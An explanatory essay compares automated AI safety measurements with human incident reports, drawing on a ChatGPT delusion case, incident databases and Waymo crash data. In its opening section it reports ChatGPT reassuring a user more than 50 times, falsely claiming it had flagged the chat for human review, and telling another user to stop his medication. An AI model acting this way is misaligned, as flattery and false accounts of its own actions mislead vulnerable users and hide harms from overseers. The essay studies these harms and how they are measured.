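# Automated measurement and human reports as evidence of AI safety

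## What counts as an automated measurement, and what counts as a human report?

Evidence about AI safety comes largely from automated measurements and human reports. An automated measurement is a number from a fixed procedure that a machine runs and scores, with no person judging each case. A human report is a person's or organisation's account of an outcome, such as a complaint, an incident report, a rating or a survey answer. The same event can appear in both, in quite different forms.

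In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and came to believe he had found a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He had no history of mental illness. New York Times reporters went through the transcript, which is more than 3,000 pages long, and DT Next published their account as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. He stopped believing this when he described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which said the chance that it was true was near zero.

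### From a harm to a record

A harm like this appears in statistics only after a series of steps, and a person decides something at each one.

Someone has to judge whether an event was a harm, and in this case the professionals disagreed. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features". Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses as well as actual harm, so the disagreement would matter less under that definition.

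Someone must then notice that something is wrong, and a user who never does has nothing to report. Brooks took three weeks to notice, and the best friend who might have stopped him was drawn into the story too.

After noticing a case like Brooks's, whoever writes it up has to decide how much of it to attribute to the chatbot. Vasan thought Brooks's cannabis use at the time was significant, since cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks disagreed, saying he had smoked for decades without trouble.

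Next, a person has to report and choose where. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's customer support and posted on Reddit. A woman whose son had a "delusional breakdown" complained to the US Federal Trade Commission instead. ChatGPT had told him to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. Hers was one of seven such complaints, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. The people who set up a reporting system also shape this step by deciding who may report, whether they are legally required to, and whether they can stay anonymous.

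Whoever receives a report decides whether to record it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an analysis of the whole transcript by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Adler found that support staff mostly sent Brooks generic replies, including tips on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. One agent did eventually acknowledge "a critical failure in the safeguards". ChatGPT had meanwhile assured Brooks that it had flagged the conversation for human review itself, which it could not do. A user could therefore believe that he had a report on file when he had none. The Reddit post was more effective, because the reporters found Brooks through it.

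Classification comes last. Editors decide whether several people's breakdowns count as one incident or several. For example, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that accepts submissions from anyone, has a single entry (number 1106) for the delusions of several people, one of whom police shot dead.

The reporting rate is the share of real events that gets through all of these steps, and small changes in the steps change it a lot. If half of harmed users notice the harm, half of those blame the chatbot, half of those report it, and the recipients record half of the reports, then one harm in sixteen is recorded. If each of those shares rises from half to six-tenths, the number of recorded harms roughly doubles, even though no more people have been harmed.

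### From a construct to a score

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated test for the kind of behaviour Brooks encountered. The test has its own chain of just as many decisions.

Researchers begin with a construct, which is what a measurement should capture. Here it is a chatbot's tendency to promote delusions, which the team divided into 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or attributing grand significance to a user's ideas. The behaviours come from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), in which Moore, Anthis and colleagues listed 53 candidates while reading chat logs and cut them to 28 by weighing how worrying each behaviour was against how often it appeared. Other teams choose their own definitions. The scoring instructions in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) include "perceiving the AI as sentient" among delusional beliefs,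 a decision that someone made once and that now applies to every conversation in the test.

The inputs to a measurement can come from real conversations or from a simulated user. *DelusionEval* used chat logs from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. Eight researchers reviewed candidate excerpts by hand and kept those that showed the behaviour they were looking for, which left 589 conversation histories. Other researchers write a simulated user, which can behave unrealistically. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), the simulated user reported being in an ambulance and then at the hospital, but kept typing as if nothing had interrupted the chat.

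Brooks's case shows how much the inputs matter. Gemini dismissed his discovery when he presented it in a new conversation. When the reporters had a Gemini model continue his ChatGPT conversation from the middle, it confirmed his breakthroughs, as ChatGPT had. Whether Gemini passed a test would therefore have depended on whether the test started new conversations or continued existing ones.

Then the system runs under conditions that the testers choose. In *DelusionEval*, the model receives the original transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes one reply, which is not added to the conversation. It runs without the commercial product's memory features. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind most of the original chats, showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of its replies in this replay, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. Moore and colleagues expected a gap because they had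 picked conversations that went badly, but they also suspect that the replay omits parts of the real product and so may understate the problem.

A grader is a language model that labels another model's output. It scores each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no. In the earlier chat-log study, Moore and colleagues set the cutoff at seven for most behaviours and at nine for those concerning harm, to reduce false alarms. Their grader agreed with human annotators at a kappa of .566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement; the annotators agreed with each other at .613. *DelusionEval* cites the same .566, although its grader is GPT-5.1 and the earlier study used Gemini 3.

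Aggregation is simple arithmetic:

score for a behaviour = replies marked "yes" ÷ all replies scored

Every "yes" counts equally, however serious it is, which is normal practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity.

Finally, someone decides whether to publish. The *DelusionEval* team published its work and disclosed funding from OpenAI and Google. Companies decide whether to publish the tests they run internally, and researchers at Stanford University have asked them to commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the outcome.

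Adler put Brooks's own transcript through part of this chain, using classifiers that OpenAI had developed in research with MIT. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed Brooks's uniqueness. The percentages come from one sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. They are useful, and Brooks could not have supplied them from memory, but they describe only what the chatbot wrote. Brooks and his friends were the ones who revealed that he was skipping meals, losing sleep and neglecting his work.

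### What "objective" and "independent" can mean

People often call automated measurements objective. This can mean that they give the same result whoever runs them or that they are accurate, and a measurement can have one of these properties without the other.

Measurements can agree and still be wrong. If a bathroom scale reads 3 kg heavy, ten people who weigh the same 20 kg suitcase on it will all read 23, whatever their moods or interests. A second scale from the same factory may have the same fault, so someone has to put a known weight on the scale to find it. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to users who grow attached to them, reports a similar problem as a cautionary result. Two graders scored the same 800 conversations and agreed well enough to pass the thresholds that researchers commonly use to approve a grader, with rank correlations as high as 0.80. A rank correlation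 measures only how similarly the graders order the conversations, so it doesn't detect a grader that marks everything two points too high, and a blind spot that both graders share increases their agreement.

The scale's constant 3 kg error is bias, an error in one direction. A needle that wobbles at random has noise. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias. If the needle typically strays 2 kg either way, the mean of 100 weighings will probably be within half a kilogram of the truth, whereas 100 weighings on the biased scale still average 23 kg. Graders have both faults. The *DelusionEval* grader runs at a setting that leaves some randomness in its output, so the same reply might score 6 on one run and 7 on the next, but these differences mostly average out over thousands of replies. A strict cutoff creates bias because it makes the grader miss real cases every time, and more data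 doesn't correct that, even the 391,562 messages in the chat-log study.

"Independent" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean independent of the people who report or of the developer. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate didn't require any of them to complain or even notice anything, but it did depend on OpenAI, whose researchers did the analysis and which chose to release it. The Pulitzer Center notes that the company has since cautioned that the estimates "come with uncertainty". The newspaper account of Brooks was outside OpenAI's control but relied wholly on Brooks coming forward. Adler needed both Brooks's permission and OpenAI's classifiers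 to produce his percentages.

### One thousand conversations

The remaining terms are easiest to see in a table, which uses invented numbers. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations and encourages a delusion in 20 of them, and a grader reads all 1,000.

| | Grader flags it | Grader does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encourages a delusion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Chatbot does not | 49 | 931 | 980 |
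| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is how often the behaviour occurs per stated unit, here 20 in 1,000 conversations, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the grader flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Even at these rates, the grader flags 65 conversations, more than three times the true number. About three in four of those flags are false alarms, so a published prevalence of 6.5% would mostly reflect the grader's mistakes. A statistician who knows both error rates can use them to estimate the true prevalence.

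This is worse when the harm is rare. OpenAI's estimate amounts to 7 users in 10,000. At that prevalence, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 10 users in 10,000, which is more than the number of real cases.

The unit of measurement also matters. OpenAI's estimate was 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages in the same analysis. GPT-5.4's score of 15.6% for delusional behaviour in *DelusionEval* is a share of replies within conversations that researchers selected because the conversations had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how likely an ordinary user is to get such a reply.

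Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures its construct. The table presupposes it, because its rows depend on knowing which 20 conversations really encouraged a delusion. In practice, people label a sample of conversations, and they disagree. Even a grader that matched their labels perfectly would only count replies, while the concern is what happens to users. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that halving a toxicity test score need not halve the harm.

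### Mixed forms

Much of the evidence in circulation is both automated measurement and human report. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories about AI harms. Its entry on Brooks, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), is a human report that a machine has sorted. The generated text wrongly gives "institutionalization", and in one place divorce, as consequences in his case. The newspaper had reported both among the wider group of users, and Brooks's divorce came before the delusion.

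Some evidence combines the two kinds. In the AI Incident Database, a named human editor handles the entry on Stein-Erik Soelberg, another ChatGPT user, but the label for the type of risk is marked "Machine-Classified". The database also files OpenAI's internal estimates as an incident, *Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions*, next to entries about single people. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes how researchers at MIT used 18 publicly reported cases to build simulated users for an automated test.

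Because these sources borrow so much from one another, the same people can appear in several of them. After his recovery, Brooks joined a support group and helped the Stanford-led team find participants. The chat-log study used the participants' chat logs, which then became the inputs for *DelusionEval*. The OECD's monitor also logged the study as a separate incident, titled *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026). The incident record and the automated test therefore draw on some of the same conversations, so someone might mistake agreement between them for independent confirmation.

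How do automated measurements and human reports compare where people have used both on the same thing? Does automated scoring remove the bias of the people who report and judge, or does it move that bias into the choice of construct, inputs and cutoff, where it is harder to see?

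## What do AI incident records leave out?

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or journalists and editors may have caught more of what went wrong. Knowing how events get into the database helps in judging between these explanations.

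### How the two main records are made

The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, stores news articles and other sources as "reports" and groups them under numbered incidents. Members of the public submit some of the reports, and editors search for others. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to accept a case only if a source describes a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or a near miss that goes beyond inconvenience. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't establish whether an allegation is true, which is why many incident titles contain the word "reportedly".

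These rules deliberately leave out a lot. An invented legal citation that a lawyer catches before filing is not an incident, and neither is an outage that affects thousands of people, unless something serious follows from it. Editors count a near miss if a robot starts moving dangerously and a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database therefore has hardly any records of safeguards that worked.

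The OECD's monitor replaces the editors with software. A company called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those that cover the same happening into an "event". OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes what happens to the events that mention AI:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant.
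2. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents (someone came to harm), hazards (someone plausibly could) or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard, whatever its label was before.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
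5. The same model decides whether the event matches one already in the monitor.

About 1,000 events go in each day and around 10 come out, although the same page elsewhere gives a daily average of 30.

This procedure treats every article the same way, and no editor's interests affect it, but it misses any harm that journalists didn't cover. The OECD accepts that its incidents are probably only a subset of all those worldwide. The monitor gives each event the label that most of its articles support, so whether the event counts as a harm or only a hazard depends on how most reporters framed it. The software collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to show up as a separate event. A case that returns to the news with a lawsuit could therefore count twice.

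The monitor logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database logged in all of 2025. The monitor's six-month average of 326 incidents a month amounts to about 3,900 a year, roughly eleven times the database's total. Stanford HAI points out that both records nevertheless show a sharp increase. That would be stronger evidence if they had separate sources, but both depend heavily on the news, so more coverage of AI raises both counts. TIME reported that the rise in the AI Incident Database partly reflects increased media coverage. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) adds no independent evidence, because it uses language models to classify reports from that same database.

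### What a 55% rise can mean

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × harm per use × reporting rate

Any combination of changes that multiplies to about 1.55 will produce the rise from 233 to 362. Here are four, all invented.

| What changed between 2024 and 2025 | Uses | Harm per use | Reporting rate | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
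| Only the reporting improved | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1.55 |
| AI became safer, but people used it twice as much | × 2 | × 0.78 | × 1 | × 1.56 |
| AI became more dangerous | × 1 | × 1.55 | × 1 | × 1.55 |
| AI became more dangerous and reporting got worse | × 2 | × 1.5 | × 0.52 | × 1.56 |

If use doubled and the reporting rate stayed the same, each use caused 22% less harm than the year before. If use and reporting both stayed the same, each use caused 55% more. The incident count is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring use and reporting separately. Use is hard to define because the database covers chatbot conversations, robotaxi journeys and facial recognition searches, which have no common unit. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

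The formula also assumes that each harm makes one entry, which often isn't true. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly over harmless images, and this counts as one incident, just as it does when a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly loses $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam. Weighting incidents by the kind or severity of the harm would help, but few had the necessary labels when the collection was reviewed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 214 of more than 750 incidents had classifications under the database's taxonomy of harms.

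The database also updates its totals for past years, as Stanford HAI notes. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, and more than 30 of them are dated 2025. The total for 2025 is therefore already well above 362. Late entries for 2024 had an extra year to arrive before Stanford HAI compared the two years, so the rise may eventually be larger than 55%.

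A survey avoids some of these problems because it has a known number of respondents. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders in both years whether their organisations had experienced AI incidents, and 8% said yes each time. Among the organisations that had, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, which suggests they were having more trouble. The survey doesn't depend on journalists, but it does depend on leaders knowing about incidents and admitting to them. An organisation that starts monitoring its AI properly will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

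### Why some harms go missing

Many people can't report a harm because they don't know about it. One entry from mid-2026 concerns an allegation that the company Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. An applicant who gets a rejection email has no reason to blame a score she has never heard of. Victims of deception have a similar problem. Stanford HAI recounts how scammers used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. The actor himself raised the alarm. One woman had nearly divorced her husband and planned to travel across the country to meet the impostor.

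Other harms become known years later. The database added a wrongful arrest in Maryland almost five years after it happened. Police allegedly based the arrest on a facial recognition lead.

By contrast, AI mistakes in court filings are unusually easy to catch, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check each citation and judges explain their sanctions in public. Between February and July 2026, the database added 29 incidents involving errors in legal documents, policy papers and journalism, and 20 involving chatbot conversations that went wrong, including those linked to suicide, delusions and violence. These counts don't show that fake citations are the more common problem. The first count is probably higher because court filings are public and chats are private. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A chatbot may not have harmed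 most of them, but even a tiny fraction would far outnumber the 20 entries.

Companies hold the best information about these private cases, and they have strong reasons not to share it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to liability. A plaintiff suing for damages has to establish a harm, and a company that carefully documents its AI's harms may have to give those documents to the plaintiff's lawyers. Technology companies already face this threat. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits waiting on the result. Companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident records, but they avoid calling them incidents.

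McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would contribute to it, but he now says this hasn't happened in the way he hoped. He advises companies to gather incidents internally and have their lawyers translate these into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it would add little to the public count because the incidents would stay inside the company.

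### Why some harms get extra attention

The count also rises when people look harder. The database added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. Part of the increase came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, which is named in the titles of at least 13 of the new incidents. Atherton, an editor at the database, had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election and worked backwards through the local press. He warns that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurs in a place. Kosovo may well have no more AI-generated political videos than its neighbours.

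Atherton had made similar searches of Balkan news sources in the previous quarter, which turned up, among other things, a series of fake medical adverts from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. Stanford HAI describes the database's coverage as skewed towards English-language media and high-visibility incidents. These searches correct that bias one region at a time, and the number of recorded incidents rises in whichever region he searches. Atherton calls the work of recording incidents "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

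Publicity about one case can also lead people to report older ones. In the spring of 2026 the database added five incidents in a row that linked ChatGPT to violence or killings, in Florida (twice), Finland, Israel and Maine. Four dated from 2025. A reporter or editor who had just read about one such case might naturally look for others, though the sequence may be a coincidence.

Media attention to a harm can also fade. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's news into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some came and went, and others declined. A theme's share could shrink because the harm has become rarer, or because it has become too common to be news, as deepfake investment scams might. In the second case, the reporting rate falls just as the harm becomes common, which is when people using the record as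 a warning most need it to be accurate.

### Cases that editors have to settle

Some harms don't divide clearly into incidents that can be counted. Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm entered the process, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. An editor could record one incident or one for every family, and that choice would change the total far more than any trend would.

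Repeated failures are also hard to count. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, with nothing to distinguish the cases. The database has a "variant" category for separate events that involve the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors can also record a disinformation campaign as one incident and a particular video from it as another. Both practices make sense for people looking for cases, but they make the total number of incidents harder to interpret.

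Harm to society as a whole is the hardest kind to record, since it may not be visible in any one person. Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the database includes such cases by choice. The editors' guide of October 2026 is stricter, and normally excludes aggregate claims that nobody can trace to identifiable events. The database nevertheless has an incident based on OpenAI's aggregate estimates of mental health emergencies among its users. The guide allows exceptions, but two careful editors could easily disagree about this one, and the monitor's models could also differ on such cases. One OECD entry from 2026 classes the funding of AI-enabled weapons as a hazard, on the grounds that the harm is credible but hasn't happened yet. The same reasoning would cover a large part of the defence industry's news.

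### What medicine can teach about reporting rates

Calculating a reporting rate requires a count of the same harms that doesn't depend on reports. In hospitals, reviewers can read a random sample of patient records for signs of harm, such as an antidote or an unplanned second operation, and check how many of the cases staff had reported. If they find 40 harms and staff had reported 8 of them, the reporting rate is 20%, and the true number of harms is about five times the reported number, or more if the patient records are incomplete too. Researchers who made such comparisons for hospital injuries and drug side effects have generally found that most cases went unreported, even though the people who failed to report them were mostly trained professionals with a system built for the purpose.

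Multiplying 362 by a rate from medicine would be a mistake. A hospital has a record for every patient, whether or not anybody complains, and doctors write down what happened to the patient's body. An AI company may have the transcript of every conversation, but harms such as an arrest, lost savings or a broken marriage happen outside the conversation. In Allan Brooks's case, the transcript couldn't show the missed meals and lost sleep. Records for driverless cars are more like a hospital's, because operators log both the miles and the crashes.

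There is also no single reporting rate that applies to all AI harms. A fake citation in a court filing might have an even chance of being recorded in the database, while a secretly scored job application has almost none. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both and would change with the mix of harms. Medicine does show, however, that people should expect a large gap between what happens and what is recorded until someone has measured it.

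### What legal duties to report add

According to the AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents. McGregor credits much of aviation's safety record to this kind of systematic collection and to a culture that treats a first failure as a chance to learn rather than a reason to punish someone. AI has neither on a comparable scale, though lawmakers have started working on reporting requirements.

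The EU AI Act requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents to national authorities. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, also requires reports to the authorities, and a 2024 Colorado law covers algorithmic discrimination. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "failure", "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting. McGregor notes that the European and Californian requirements apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and share reports on a large scale doesn't exist yet.

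The main advantage of a reporting duty over a newspaper archive is that the duty falls on whoever has the logs. A company would have to report a qualifying incident even if no journalist had heard of it. The authorities would also know which companies ought to be reporting, so they could question one that never did.

But the company still makes several of the decisions that determine the reporting rate. It has to notice the incident, conclude that its system helped cause it, and judge the result serious enough to report. Companies could dispute each of these points, and the fear of lawsuits that keeps them quiet now would give them a reason to. For example, a psychiatrist and a therapist disagreed about whether Brooks had been psychotic, and a company's lawyers could use that disagreement to argue against reporting his case. Most of the scams and faked images in the AI Incident Database probably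 wouldn't count as "serious" anyway, so a legal register and a public database would record largely different incidents.

A new reporting duty also changes the incident count by itself. If a law doubles the reporting rate for some kind of incident, the recorded total for that kind doubles in the law's first year even though nothing has become more dangerous. Anyone comparing the years before and after the law would need to exclude the newly reportable cases or start a new series.

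### Harms that nobody had thought to look for

All these problems affect estimates of rates and trends. They matter much less for establishing that a harm exists, because one well-documented case can do that, however many others went unreported.

Human reports have an advantage over fixed tests, because researchers who build a test must first choose what to measure, and they can choose only from the harms they have thought of. The database contains many harms that would be hard to think of in advance. In two separate cases in Florida, scammers reportedly took the details of a family's missing dog, generated a picture of it, and asked the owners to pay a fake vet's bill. In South Korea, an AI-generated image reportedly misled the authorities in Daejeon who were searching for an escaped wolf. In a software project, an AI agent finished a task that the maintainers had set aside for a new contributor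 to learn from. The agent succeeded by most measures of ability, and this became an incident only because a person knew what the task was for.

The same goes for harms that don't come from a bad answer. One user built a "boyfriend" in ChatGPT, spent more than 20 hours a week with it, and described intense grief whenever the chatbot reached its memory limit and the relationship started over. A grader could have read every reply and found nothing wrong, because the harm came from the reset.

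Reports like these can also lead to better tests. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who analysed over 35,000 conversation excerpts from an online community for users of Replika, an AI companion app. They identified six categories of harm, including the chatbot's verbal abuse of users and its betrayals of the relationship. Stanford HAI observes that most AI safety frameworks don't cover such harms, because their designers had factual errors and toxic outputs in mind. *DelusionEval* also exists only because people who had come to harm shared their chat logs.

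## What do driverless cars show about comparing logged and reported crashes?

A driverless car's cameras and other sensors run for the whole journey, so its operator usually learns of any crash, even a scrape, almost at once. When a human driver scrapes a parked car, the scrape enters the statistics only if somebody calls the police or makes an insurance claim. Comparing driverless cars with human drivers therefore means comparing logged crashes with reported ones, for the same kind of event in the same cities. One operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage, which researchers need to calculate its crash rate.

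### What companies must report

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involve automation. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads if the automated system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The reporting duties depend on whether the system does all the driving or only assists a driver who has to keep watching the road.

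| Deadline | System does the driving | System assists a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, except that a tow-away alone doesn't count |
| The 15th of the next month | Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Nothing |

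A news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the claims. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three fields as confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative (the company's written description of what happened).

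Under the stricter earlier versions, companies had one day to report a serious crash, and driverless operators had to report even trivial contact. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the example of a car that scrapes its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. The higher threshold should reduce the number of reports from mid-2025 even if the cars drive as before. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, criticised a different change, which ended the reporting of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a vehicle being towed.

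Logging also varies between companies. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that has to hear about them from owners. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage, so the public can't adjust the crash counts for fleet size.

### How many human crashes go unreported

For human drivers, researchers have to estimate how many crashes are never reported to the police. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a report for NHTSA, estimated that over half of all crashes and about a third of injury crashes went unreported, according to the summary in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Traffic Safety Pulse News reports that the estimate draws on consumer surveys and observation inside cars.

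Other estimates are quite different. A telephone survey that NHTSA sponsored in 1981 put the unreported share at 47%. A later survey, completed in 2010 and covering 2,299 crashes, put it at about 30%. The surveys are human reports too, so they depend on people remembering minor crashes and being willing to mention them to a stranger.

Unreported crashes can change whether human drivers or driverless cars appear to crash more often. Suppose human drivers have 2 reported crashes per million miles and a driverless car has 3 logged ones. If 60% of human crashes go unreported, the 2 reported crashes are only 40% of the total, so the true human rate is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 per million miles, which is higher than the driverless car's rate.

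| Share of human crashes that go unreported | Corrected human rate per million miles | Driverless rate | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 3 | Human |
| 30% | 2.9 | 3 | Human, barely |
| 47% | 3.8 | 3 | Driverless |
| 60% | 5.0 | 3 | Driverless |

In this example, which driver looks safer changes once a third of crashes go unreported. One of NHTSA's two telephone surveys gives an unreported share above a third and the other gives a share below it, so the result depends on which survey is used.

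This correction doesn't close a second gap, which comes from differences in what has to be reported. A person who taps another bumper and leaves no mark hasn't failed to report anything, because no rule requires a report. Under the older versions of the order, the operator of a driverless car had to report the same tap.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Both gaps appear in the real figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 455 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in NHTSA's data for 2021 to 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in those years, so it had roughly nine crashes per million miles. That is more than twice the rate of about four per million that police recorded for human drivers in the same cities. Doubling the human rate to allow for unreported crashes brings it to about eight, but Waymo's nine still include contacts that no driver would have had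 to report.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, dealt with both gaps by narrowing the driverless record instead. They started with 1,692 reports from all the operators and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded the roughly one quarter that weren't crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. Three researchers read the narratives of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known operator. At least two had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

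They judged that only 22% of the crashes would or might have been reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. For human drivers, Collision Repair Mag gives 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. By this count, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers.

A count of 64 could easily be 16 higher or lower by chance, which would put the reduction between about 61% and 76%. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from the researchers' judgement, but they would have had to wrongly dismiss about 140 Waymo crashes for Waymo's true rate to equal the human one. So Waymo's advantage over the average driver on these streets is probably real, though its size is less certain.

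The advantage also varies widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one crash more or less would greatly change the Austin result. The overall 68% figure pools the cities, and human and Waymo miles may not have been split among them in the same proportions.

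Waymo's cars don't seem to avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were themselves hit from behind 40% less often. If abrupt braking were causing many crashes, Waymo's cars should have been hit from behind more often than human drivers were.

The IIHS paper is a preprint that hasn't yet passed peer review. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Jang summarises is by Kusano and colleagues, whose papers Teoh and colleagues describe as Waymo's own reports. It appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. In their earlier paper, on 7.1 million miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported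 crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

Kusano and colleagues corrected in the opposite direction from IIHS, by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues call this reasonable, but point out that it assumes unreported crashes resemble the minor ones that driverless operators log. Their own method avoids that assumption but relies on three people's opinions. They also consider their method unsustainable, because someone has to read every narrative and the number of crashes keeps growing.

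Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on police reports or on Waymo's descriptions of its crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer, so better vehicles explain little of the difference. Claims are also human reports, and people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbour. But that would increase the claims against Waymo, so it can't explain why Waymo had fewer.

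These studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two incident databases that both rely on news reports. But the studies aren't fully independent, because they all depend on Waymo's mileage data, and IIHS also took its crash narratives from Waymo, the company it was assessing.

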